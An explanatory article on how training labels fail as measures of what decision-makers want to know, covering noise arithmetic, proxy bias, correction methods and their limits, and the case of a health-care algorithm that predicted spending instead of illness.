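# Refusing to model a target because its labels cannot be trusted

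## What a label is and how it can fail

Supervised learning is the standard way to build a computer model that makes predictions. The builder gathers past cases, each with features and a label. Features are the facts known at the time of prediction, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and medical history. The label is the recorded answer that the model learns to reproduce, such as whether the patient died. A training program adjusts the model to match the labels as often as possible, and the builder then runs it on new cases whose answers are not yet known. Hospitals use such models to assign scarce care, courts use them to help decide whom to release before trial, and banks use them to grant loans. AI companies also train a reward model on judgments of chatbot replies, with labels such as "response A preferred", and then use the reward model's scores to train another model.

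Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe training as an optimization problem. A loss function penalizes each wrong answer, and the program searches a family of candidate models for the one with the smallest average loss on the labeled cases. But the builder cares about the average loss over the whole population from which the cases came. The difference between the two averages is the generalization gap. To estimate it, builders hold back some labeled cases, train on the rest, and score the finished model on the held-back cases.

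Testing a model on cases kept out of its training guards against memorization but not against bad labels, because the training and test cases come from the same records. If a hospital's records omit a disease in some group of patients, the test labels omit it too, and a model that misses the disease in exactly those patients gets a perfect score. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this the "label-matching" conception of accuracy, under which a model is 100% accurate if and only if its outputs match every label in the test data. Tal finds that medical researchers consistently report accuracy this way.

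### The construct behind the target

In measurement theory, a construct is what a decision-maker wants to know. In an example from Hardt and Recht, the construct is mathematical ability, and an exam is a procedure for measuring it. A school that wants to find its most able pupils has records of exam marks but not of ability, so it makes the exam mark its target, the measurable quantity that the model predicts in place of the construct. Each past pupil's mark is a label. If an able pupil panics in exams, their marks understate their ability, and a model that predicts marks well will forecast the poor mark. A target is called a proxy when it differs from the construct and builders use it because somebody already records it.

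*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates measurement from prediction. In the measurement step, the builder chooses a recorded proxy for the construct, and in the prediction step, the model learns to forecast that proxy. Held-back data can test only the prediction, because the construct appears nowhere in the data. A builder who simply takes a column from a database is still assuming that the column and the construct are the same thing. One check that the researchers recommend, borrowed from earlier work on child welfare, is the "Oracle Test", in which the builder imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what worries remain. For example, a model that predicted exam marks perfectly would still underrate a pupil who knows the material but panics in exams.

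### Four kinds of failure

Labels go wrong in four main ways.

1. Random error: a tired clerk now and then ticks the wrong box, with no pattern in whose.
2. A proxy that differs from the construct: an arrest record shows whom the police caught, which is not the same as who committed a crime.
3. Outcomes changed by earlier decisions, or decision dependency: doctors rush a patient into intensive care, the patient lives, and the file shows a survivor.
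4. A construct on which competent judges disagree: one careful reader finds a remark offensive, another does not, and each gives the same answer a month later.

A single dataset can have several of these problems. For example, re-arrest is a proxy for crime, and it is recorded only for defendants whom a judge chose to release.

### Why more data cures only random error

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses height to show when averaging removes error. Each time someone measures a person with a ruler, the result is slightly too high or too low, but the average of many measurements approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would give a precise figure that is too high, and further off for men than for women. Label bias is error that differs systematically between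 kinds of people or cases.

For yes-or-no labels the harmless case has an exact form, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out from work that Angluin and Laird published in 1988. Suppose that every label has the same chance η of being flipped, below one half, whatever the case. A model with true error rate e can disagree with a faulty label in two ways. Either the label is right and the model wrong, with probability (1 − η)e, or the label is wrong and the model right, with probability η(1 − e). The sum is

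disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)e.

If a fifth of the labels are flipped, a model that is wrong 5% of the time appears to be wrong 23% of the time, and a model that is wrong 10% of the time appears to be wrong 26% of the time. The better model still has the lower measured error rate, so a builder with enough cases will still pick it.

The price is paid in sample size. To choose among H candidate models, one of which is perfect, and to end up with a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

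2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

cases. For a thousand candidates, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 8,500 cases when the labels are clean, 23,500 when a fifth are wrong, and 212,000 when two fifths are wrong. That is expensive, but money can buy it.

Random label errors do more damage in a test than in training data, because a test treats every label as the truth. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that pairs of nearly equal replies can be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but still make poor test questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of 10,980 images, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images that a relabeling project or a pair of judges had flagged as mislabeled.

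This arithmetic does not apply to a proxy. More arrest records make a model better at predicting arrests, but they don't remove the difference between arrests and crime. Adding features can make the model's estimates of crime worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, and the neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior. Where police arrest more readily, it takes fewer offenses to acquire the same record, so the person in the heavily policed neighborhood has probably offended less. A model that includes neighborhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, but if the prediction is used to estimate future crime, it wrongly ranks that person as the higher risk.

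The researchers' general result is that leaving out a feature improves prediction of the true outcome if the feature enters the model linearly and, with the other features held fixed, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs. The builder can compute the correlation with the proxy but not the one with the true outcome, because the true outcome is missing. When the recorded and true outcomes differ only by independent noise, the researchers find that extra information generally helps, in line with the usual advice.

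With decision dependency, labels can be accurate and still mislead. Tal retells a case from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The labels were deaths, and there is no reason to think they were miscounted. A neural network predicted them well, with an AUC of 0.86, meaning that it ranked a patient who died above one who survived 86% of the time. But a second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Conversations with physicians revealed the likely reason. They treated asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively, often straight in intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that followed the model would have given these patients low priority for admission.

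More files from the same hospitals would only have added more asthmatics whom the same care had saved. Doctors wanted to know who would die if every patient got equal care. The files don't record that, and a hospital could only observe it by withholding the extra treatment from asthmatics. Causal methods can sometimes estimate what would have happened under different care, but Guerdan and colleagues point out that the standard methods cannot fully correct the problem when unrecorded information, such as a doctor's impression at the bedside, shaped both the past decisions and the outcomes.

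Disagreement among judges is harder to classify, because only some of it is error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates the causes. A label can be wrong because the item is hard, because the labeler has a standing habit such as strictness, or because the labeler was tired that day. Labels can also differ without anyone being mistaken, because labelers hold different stable and defensible views of what the right answer is. The paper applies this scheme to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other and had written down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed the pooled answers, including their own, without knowing who had given which.

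When labels were checked against the consensus answer, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. But when each annotator's labels were checked against that person's own later verdict, the odds of a mistake were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on the others. Much of the apparent error therefore came from annotators who read the items differently and stuck to their readings. The factor of nine needs some discounting because the researchers derived their marker of ambiguity from the annotation patterns themselves, but the contrast between the two results is still informative.

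They also propose telling the situations apart by looking at where the disagreement falls. It is reasonable to assume a single true answer if the disagreement is concentrated on items that confuse everyone, but not if it follows particular labelers, and particular pairs who endorse each other's reasoning. In the second case, hiring more labelers would measure the split of opinion more precisely without showing that the minority is wrong. Whose reading should count is a question of values, and Jacobs and Wallach, writing about rival definitions of fairness, want people to argue such questions openly instead of hiding them in mathematics.

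### From better labels to refusal

An organization that finds its labels inadequate has five options, from mildest to most severe: collect better labels, change the target, reweight the data or model the label error, narrow how the model is used, or refuse to model the target.

Better labels often come from expert review. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts the apparent errors of AI models on physics tests into wrong answers by the model, right answers that the grader failed to recognize, and defective questions or reference solutions. Only the wrong answers count against the model. Where the true outcome is too costly to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a subset. Even a subset too small for training can provide an independent measurement of the construct against which to check the labels.

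*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) examines how builders choose among these responses in practice, drawing on interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care. One, working on animal diseases, went back to the clinicians 20 to 30 times to refine a definition. Another, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, changed the target from a heart condition to kidney function because the heart condition was hard to predict. The new target was easier to predict but controversial, because some of the model's features were closely related to the way the outcome was defined. Changing the target can improve validity, as when a health system predicts illness instead of spending, but this change was made for predictability. Several participants had hard cutoffs for predictive performance, an AUC of 0.7 in one case, but adjusted their standards for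 validity to the circumstances, which suggests that the temptation to choose targets for predictability is a persistent one.

Reweighting the data and modeling the error are forms of debiasing, which means changing the data, the training or the outputs to remove the effect of label bias. Both require knowing how the errors arose, which can seldom be learned from the biased labels alone.

Narrowing the use means keeping the model but letting less depend on it. The diabetes modeler tolerated the kidney target because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic. Another participant predicted pupils' reading ability from an early lesson in teaching software, and used the predictions to judge whether changes to the software helped weak readers.

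Refusal is a decision by people or institutions not to predict or optimize a target at all. One of the fifteen interviewees reached this decision about a model meant to flag patients at risk of celiac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results accurately, but doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked sick, and the clinic would have run the model on everyone who came in. The team considered several workarounds, found none feasible, and dropped the project. The model's test score did not reveal the flaw, and the data scientist found it only by asking how patients had got into the data.

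Refusing to model a target differs from building a model that abstains on some cases. Some systems hand individual cases to a person, and a chatbot may decline a single request, but the organization still predicts or optimizes the same target everywhere else. Abstention also tends to depend on the labels that are in doubt. Guerdan and colleagues list five methods for combining human and model judgment, including methods that route each case to one or the other, and all five assume that the proxy is identical to the wanted outcome. The pneumonia model would have had no basis for referring the asthmatics to a person, since its labels indicated that they were safe.

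If an organization refuses to build a model, someone still has to choose which patients to test for celiac disease. Without a model, doctors would presumably test the patients who look ill to them, the same practice that made the labels unreliable. An organization can therefore refuse too early as well as too late. When do labels measure the construct so poorly that an organization should stop trying to repair them and not model the target?

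## Why biased labels often cannot be repaired from the data alone

An analyst who wants to repair biased labels has to work backwards from the records to what really happened. For yes-or-no labels, the arithmetic is short. Suppose a registry should list everyone who has a certain disease, and let p be the true share of people who have it. The registry can list a healthy person, which is a false positive, or miss a sick one, which is a false negative. Let a be the share of healthy people on the list and b the share of sick people missing from it. The list then contains (1 − b)p of the population who are sick and a(1 − p) who are healthy, which adds up to

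recorded rate = a + (1 − a − b)p.

Take 1,000 people, of whom 200 are sick, and a registry that lists 5% of the healthy and misses 30% of the sick. It contains 140 sick people and 40 healthy ones. The recorded rate of 18% is close to the true 20%, even though 100 people have the wrong label. To get from 18% back to 20%, the analyst rearranges the formula:

p = (recorded rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. It has lately become popular among researchers who use one AI model to grade the output of others. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it, estimating a and b from a smaller set of answers whose correct grades are known. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 labeled pairs of comments from two reviewers of the same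 scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. On 164 checked pairs, it correctly labeled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so a is about 3% and b about 13%. The researchers used those rates to correct its labels on 65,704 pairs. If it labels 10% of a batch similar, the corrected figure is about 8%.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of a and b. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates for a film catalog from only three checked examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the recorded rate for that batch is zero, the formula gives zero or less whatever a and b are.

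If a and b add up to 1, the denominator is zero. Sick and healthy people are then equally likely to be on the list, so the list contains no information about p. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator requires a grader that does better than random guessing, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a denominator of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the estimate.

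A single pair of error rates is also not enough if errors are more common in some kinds of cases than in others. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes class-conditional error, which depends only on the true answer, from instance-dependent error, which also depends on the particular case. If the error is instance-dependent, the analyst needs a separate a and b for each kind of case.

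*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a proxy's error rates can differ between a population and a group within it. The paper reanalyzes data on a program that gave extra care to high-risk patients, using medical costs as a proxy for medical need. The proxy had a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 38% in the whole population. Among patients enrolled in the program, the rates were 64% and 13%, probably because closer supervision led to higher costs. Suppose that half the enrollees truly had high needs. The proxy would mark about 76% of them as high-need, and correcting that figure with the whole population's error rates would give an impossible estimate of 154%.

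### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose the registry covers two groups of equal size and never lists a healthy person, so a is zero. It lists 10% of the first group and 5% of the second. At least two explanations fit these figures.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate | 10% | 5% |
| Unequal detection | 20% sick, half of them listed | 20% sick, a quarter of them listed |
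| Equal detection | 20% sick, half of them listed | 10% sick, half of them listed |

The two groups may be equally sick, with the registry missing more cases in the second, or the registry may detect cases equally well in both and the second group may be healthier. Both explanations predict exactly the same records. A million more entries would measure the recorded rates of 10% and 5% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Details about each person don't help either, because halving everyone's true risk in the second group and doubling their chance of being listed if sick leaves every recorded probability unchanged.

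Fairness constraints computed from the registry have the same problem. A fairness constraint requires some statistic of a model to be equal across groups. A builder might require that, among people the model rates at 10% risk, 10% in each group are in the registry. If half of the sick people in each group are detected, 20% of the people with this rating are sick in both groups, and the model treats the groups alike. If half are detected in the first group but only a quarter in the second, 20% are sick in the first group and 40% in the second. The model then badly underrates the second group's risk while still satisfying the constraint.

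### What can settle the question

The most direct remedy is to measure the construct in a way that doesn't depend on the registry. Doctors could examine a random sample of 400 people from the second group. They would expect to find about 80 sick people if detection is unequal and 40 if it is equal, and chance would typically shift either number by only six to eight. The sample has to include people who are not on the registry, because examining only those on it would reveal false positives but no missed cases.

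Without such a sample, the analyst needs an assumption and a reason to believe it. Guerdan and colleagues describe a family of such assumptions, called anchors. If the error rates are the same for everyone in a group, the recorded probability rises in a straight line with the true one, so two known points are enough to determine the line. Patients cleared by a very reliable test can provide one point, since any of them on the list are false positives. Patients with a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis can provide another, as can an outside estimate of the overall true rate.

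In the two-group example, where a is known, one anchor is enough to find the second group's true rate. If the registry lists a quarter of that group's biopsy-confirmed patients, the detection rate is 25% and the true rate is 20%. But this works only if the registry lists confirmed patients no more often than other sick people, which is doubtful, because anyone who has had a biopsy has already reached a hospital.

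A corrected model may still be inaccurate even when the assumption behind the correction is true. Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on 60,000 artificial cases for which the anchor assumptions held exactly. A model trained on the true outcomes was right 77% of the time. Their correction reached 73% to 75% when they supplied the true error rates, but only 65% to 69% when it estimated them. In two of the five settings, a model with no correction did better than the one using estimated rates, once by more than eight points.

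Several raters can sometimes take the place of checked labels. A single list of labels gives only the recorded rate, which is not enough to work out the error rates a and b and the true rate p. If three raters label every case, there are eight possible patterns of yes and no, which give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns, two error rates for each rater and the true rate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses this approach to correct a model's probability estimates. With only two raters, it splits the cases into two groups with different true rates, which gives six equations for six unknowns.

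They tested the method on four datasets whose labels they had flipped at random. On the income dataset, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting the model to the raw labels widened the gap to 9.2 points, while their correction reduced it to 0.8.

The method requires raters who make their mistakes independently. Hanada and Futami also tried it on photographs that three people had each sorted into animals and vehicles. Although independence was not guaranteed there, the method still improved the model. But shared errors are more likely in a registry than in photographs. If three clinics all miss the people who never see a doctor, their records will agree, and an analyst who uses this method will mistake the agreement for accuracy.

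Two other recent methods look for trustworthy labels within the data. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) starts with a subset presumed clean, adds cases whose labels match a model's predictions early in training, and uses the enlarged subset to estimate the error rates. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) divides the data into clean and suspicious parts, trains one model to predict true labels and another to predict how labels go wrong, and then chooses the most probable label for each suspicious case.

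Both rely on a model learning the correct pattern from the supposedly clean part. That is reasonable when errors are scattered exceptions. But if the registry misses three quarters of the second group's sick people, most people in that group who look sick are labeled "healthy", and a model will learn that pattern. The correctly labeled sick people will then look like the mistakes.

### Bounds, and when they are too wide

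An analyst who cannot establish the detection rate may still be able to defend a range for it. If the registry catches between 25% and 50% of the second group's cases and never lists a healthy person, the true rate is between 10% and 20%. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. A health service that screens every group with a true rate above 8% should screen this one. If the threshold were 15%, the service could not tell from this range whether to screen the group.

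Weaker assumptions widen the bounds quickly. If as many as 2% of healthy people might be on the list, the lower bound drops to about 6%, and the bounds no longer settle even the 8% decision. If instead detection in the first group could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, as in the second, the first group's true rate is between 20% and 40%. The second group's true rate could then be anywhere from a quarter of the first group's to equal to it.

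Bounds on a model's own error rates can be wider still, because they depend on which people the registry missed as well as how many. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives such bounds for labels that miss cases but contain no false positives. Suppose the registry lists 50 of 1,000 people from the second group, and a model flags 100 of the 1,000, including 30 of those 50. The model appears to miss 40% of the sick.

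Even if the analyst learns that exactly 100 people are sick, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The model missed 20 of the 100 if it flagged all 50 of the unlisted sick people, and 70 if it flagged none of them. On two criminal justice datasets, the researchers found that even small label biases could call fairness findings into question.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, applied a more general version of this analysis to 14 datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. They judged that 69% had biased proxy labels. For many fairness measures, realistic amounts of bias produced bounds too wide to be informative. The most robust measure was demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Its calculation doesn't use the labels, so bad labels can't distort it, but it also can't show whether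 the model flags the right people.

### When more features make predictions worse

Builders who are unhappy with a model often give it more features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose example of neighborhoods and arrests showed that this can backfire, also give a formula for the damage. Train a small model on some basic features and a large model on the same features plus one more, both to predict the proxy. Let V be the variance that the extra feature adds to the predictions, and let C be the covariance between the large model's predictions and the true outcome, both averaged with the basic features held fixed. Measured against the true outcome,

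squared error of the large model − squared error of the small model = V − 2C.

The extra feature therefore helps only if C is more than half of V. If the proxy is the truth plus independent noise, C equals V. If the feature has no relation to the true outcome once the basic features are fixed, C is zero and the feature can only do harm.

The two groups in the registry show why this is hard to apply. A model without group membership gives everyone a risk of 7.5%, while a model with it gives 10% to the first group and 5% to the second. If detection is unequal, the true rates are the same, C is zero, and adding group membership makes the predictions worse. If detection is equal, C is twice V, and adding group membership improves the predictions. Whether to use the feature therefore depends on whether detection is equal, which cannot be determined from the records.

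The researchers faced this difficulty in data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They used re-arrest as a proxy for offending and, because nobody records every offense, simulated true offending under a range of assumptions. The extra feature was whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Including this feature made predictions of offending worse if people arrested in those areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

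The researchers could test a second example directly. It used synthetic records that imitate those of patients considered for extra care, and the records included a measure of need, which was whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the following year. One model predicted costs from 150 features, including demographics and past spending. Another used only the 128 features that described current health, and it found more of the high-need patients at every program size. Without the data on chronic diseases, the researchers would have had no direct way to tell that the larger model was worse.

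### Tracing how the labels arose

All these methods depend on beliefs about where the errors come from. A causal diagram makes such beliefs explicit by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, uses one to separate five sources of bias. Measurement error can affect any proxy, while the other four arise when past decisions influenced the outcomes or determined which outcomes anyone recorded. The paper also lists what existing corrections assume, and most address only one or two of the five. Fixing one problem at a time was not enough in the artificial data from their other paper, where models that corrected only for label errors or only for the effects of treatment stopped improving by 50,000 cases.

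Guerdan and colleagues recommend indirect checks, such as training a model on one proxy and testing it against others, because held-out data can't test the link between a proxy and the construct it stands for. They also warn that researchers often design artificial data around the problem their method solves, so good results may not carry over to real records.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines when a fairness check on a proxy is informative about the true outcome. The check is whether people with the same risk score have the same outcome rate in every group. The paper considers proxies that the true outcome causes, as illness causes spending. Such a proxy is unbiased if, among people with the same true outcome, it doesn't depend on the group. The registry meets this condition exactly when detection is equal across groups.

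If the proxy is unbiased, a model that fails the check on the proxy also fails it on the true outcome. Passing is weaker evidence, because noise in the proxy can hide a real difference. But if an unbiased proxy is itself a cause of the true outcome, a model that passes on the proxy also passes on the true outcome, and one that fails on the proxy may still pass on the true outcome. If the proxy is biased, then under some further assumptions a model that passes on the proxy must fail on the true outcome.

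The researchers tested this on the same kind of synthetic patient records, treating spending as a biased proxy for health and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. When the model did not use race, White patients had higher spending than Black patients with the same risk score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race to the model nearly eliminated the spending gap at the score that would trigger a referral but widened the gap in chronic conditions, so a builder who looked only at spending would have counted the change as a success.

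The approach needs at least one unbiased proxy, and Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear how to identify a biased proxy without one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* offers a statistic called AEquity for choosing between candidate labels. Among high-risk patients, its value differed significantly between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but not when the label was active chronic conditions. AEquity therefore helps an organization that already has a better label, but not one whose available labels all miss the same people.

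## Health-care spending as a measure of illness: a bad target that was replaced

Many American health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems buy software to help decide whom to enroll. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The software predicted health-care spending, which was a bad measure of illness, but the hospital's files contained better measures, so the researchers could change the target instead of giving up on prediction. The synthetic patient records that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used imitate the data from this study.

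### Why the software predicted cost

The software predicts a patient's total medical spending for the next year from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs include diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrollment, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrollment. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

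Cost was a reasonable first choice. Insurance claims record it well, sick people generally cost more, and one purpose of the programs is to save money. The Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some organizations want to know who will be expensive so that they can reduce total spending. Cost is what these organizations want to predict, rather than a proxy for illness.

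A health system looking for its sickest patients needs to measure illness rather than spending, and illness leads to spending only if the patient gets treated. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went to specialists and inpatient surgery, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

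Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other barriers, such as transport, child care and work, and relations between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the causes, spending misses more illness in Black patients than in White patients, so a single pair of error rates for all patients cannot correct it.

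### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. For each patient they had the software's scores, the spending that followed, and medical records with laboratory results.

The software predicted spending well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers calculated from earlier medical studies that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

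These comparisons would be misleading if the program had already improved the health of the patients it enrolled, a case of decision dependency. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of that kind.

They then simulated removing the health gap at the cutoff. They compared a White patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it, swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those marked for automatic enrollment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which aren't available when a model makes its predictions, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

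Optum, which sells the software, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use many other kinds of data to select patients (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*). The enrollment figures are evidence against this defense, at least at the hospital in the study. Doctors there saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enroll, but 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

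The company also argued that it had designed the software to predict cost, not to guide decisions about care. Obermeyer agreed that it predicted cost equally well for both groups, but told Massive Science that "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk".

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers then ran each model on the remaining data, and the table describes the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

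| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

With chronic conditions as the label, the top group contained more illness and almost as much avoidable cost, and the share of Black patients nearly doubled. The group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which is a loss for an organization that wants to find its most expensive patients. But the researchers cite evidence that care-management programs don't reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent the sudden declines that put people in the hospital.

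The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the features or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This repair depended on a second source of truth, a measurement of the construct that analysts can check the labels against because it was collected independently of them. Spending data alone would have fit two explanations, as the registry's recorded rates of 10% and 5% did. Black patients might have cost less because they were healthier, or because they received less care for the same illnesses. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which don't depend on spending, ruled out the first. The medical records also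 supplied the new label and a way to check whether it helped.

### The ideal-target test

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turned the case into a procedure for health organizations. An organization first identifies the decision a tool informs and what the tool should ideally tell the decision-maker. That information is the "ideal target", which is close to a construct in measurement theory. The variable the model predicts is the "actual target". The organization then plots patients' average ideal target at each score, separately for each group. If groups with the same scores differ in their needs, the tool is biased, however well it predicts its actual target.

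Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* recommends the same test to regulators. They could apply it without access to a model's inner workings, because it requires only the scores and data on the outcome that matters.

Identifying the ideal target takes expert judgment, as an emergency-department example in the playbook shows. Nearly every emergency department in the country sorts arriving patients with an index based partly on the resources each patient will probably use, and resource use varies with race and insurance. At one hospital, doctors and nurses listed the serious conditions they would not want to miss, and a team translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the records. The index caught these conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients. The team concentrated on missed cases because a quick examination of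 someone who turns out to be fine takes few resources. In a care-management program, by contrast, each unnecessary enrollment takes a place from someone else.

Under the heading "Retrain Biased Algorithms (or Throw Them Out)", the playbook recommends first trying a label closer to the ideal target, then collecting new data. If neither works well enough, it recommends suspending or abandoning the tool, so the test can end in refusal. But an organization can run the test only if it has some measure of the ideal target, which is easier to get for diabetes than for creditworthiness, another of the playbook's examples.

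### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

The number of active chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. The playbook acknowledges this and adds that clinics measure blood pressure only in patients who show up. Its list of risky targets includes predicting the onset of a disease from diagnosis codes, because the chance that a doctor records a code varies with insurance and hospital billing practices.

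*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, and most of all in Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, compared the medical records of 134,513 American volunteers with the conditions the volunteers reported having, to measure how much illness the records omit. For 29 of 37 conditions, the records missed significantly more cases among people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. People with these problems had an average of 2.0 missing diagnoses, compared with 1.7 for the others. The records missed 47% of high blood pressure cases in the first group and 41% in the second. The difference is modest, and patients can be wrong about their own conditions, but the records clearly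 omitted much of the illness in both groups.

Zink and colleagues also trained a model to predict new cases of type 2 diabetes. It flagged 66% of the recorded cases among people with no access problems and 57% among those who had delayed care. Adding self-reported conditions raised the rate for people with cost problems from 58% to 69%. But the researchers couldn't verify the diabetes labels. If the model failed to flag someone with undiagnosed diabetes, that would count as a correct prediction.

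Black volunteers were also more likely than White volunteers to report trouble getting care. If the hospital's records in the 2019 study missed more illness among Black patients for the same reason, the true gap in health at equal scores was larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured, which would strengthen the finding that the cost model was biased. The 84% reduction is less certain because it counts only recorded conditions, so illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed don't count against either the old model or the new one.

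New measurements can reduce the problem. The playbook describes a partner that wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to diabetics with high blood sugar. Treating untested patients as healthy would have hidden those who never see a doctor, so the partner trained a model only on tested patients, ran it on everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest scores. The celiac model was also trained only on tested patients, but that team found no workable way around the problem. The kits can show whether the people the model flags have high blood sugar. The partner would also have to test some people with low scores to find out whom the model misses.

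Even a perfect record of illness would not fully identify the right patients. Health systems want to know who will benefit most from extra care, and they assume the sickest will. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the benefit is a harder, causal problem. Tal points out that better labels alone cannot completely solve this kind of problem, which also arose with the asthmatics who had pneumonia.

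### Later tests and changes in practice

Later work supports the switch to chronic conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduced AEquity, a statistic that estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in a group. When total cost defined the high-risk patients, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. The difference was also significant when avoidable cost was used, but not when chronic conditions were.

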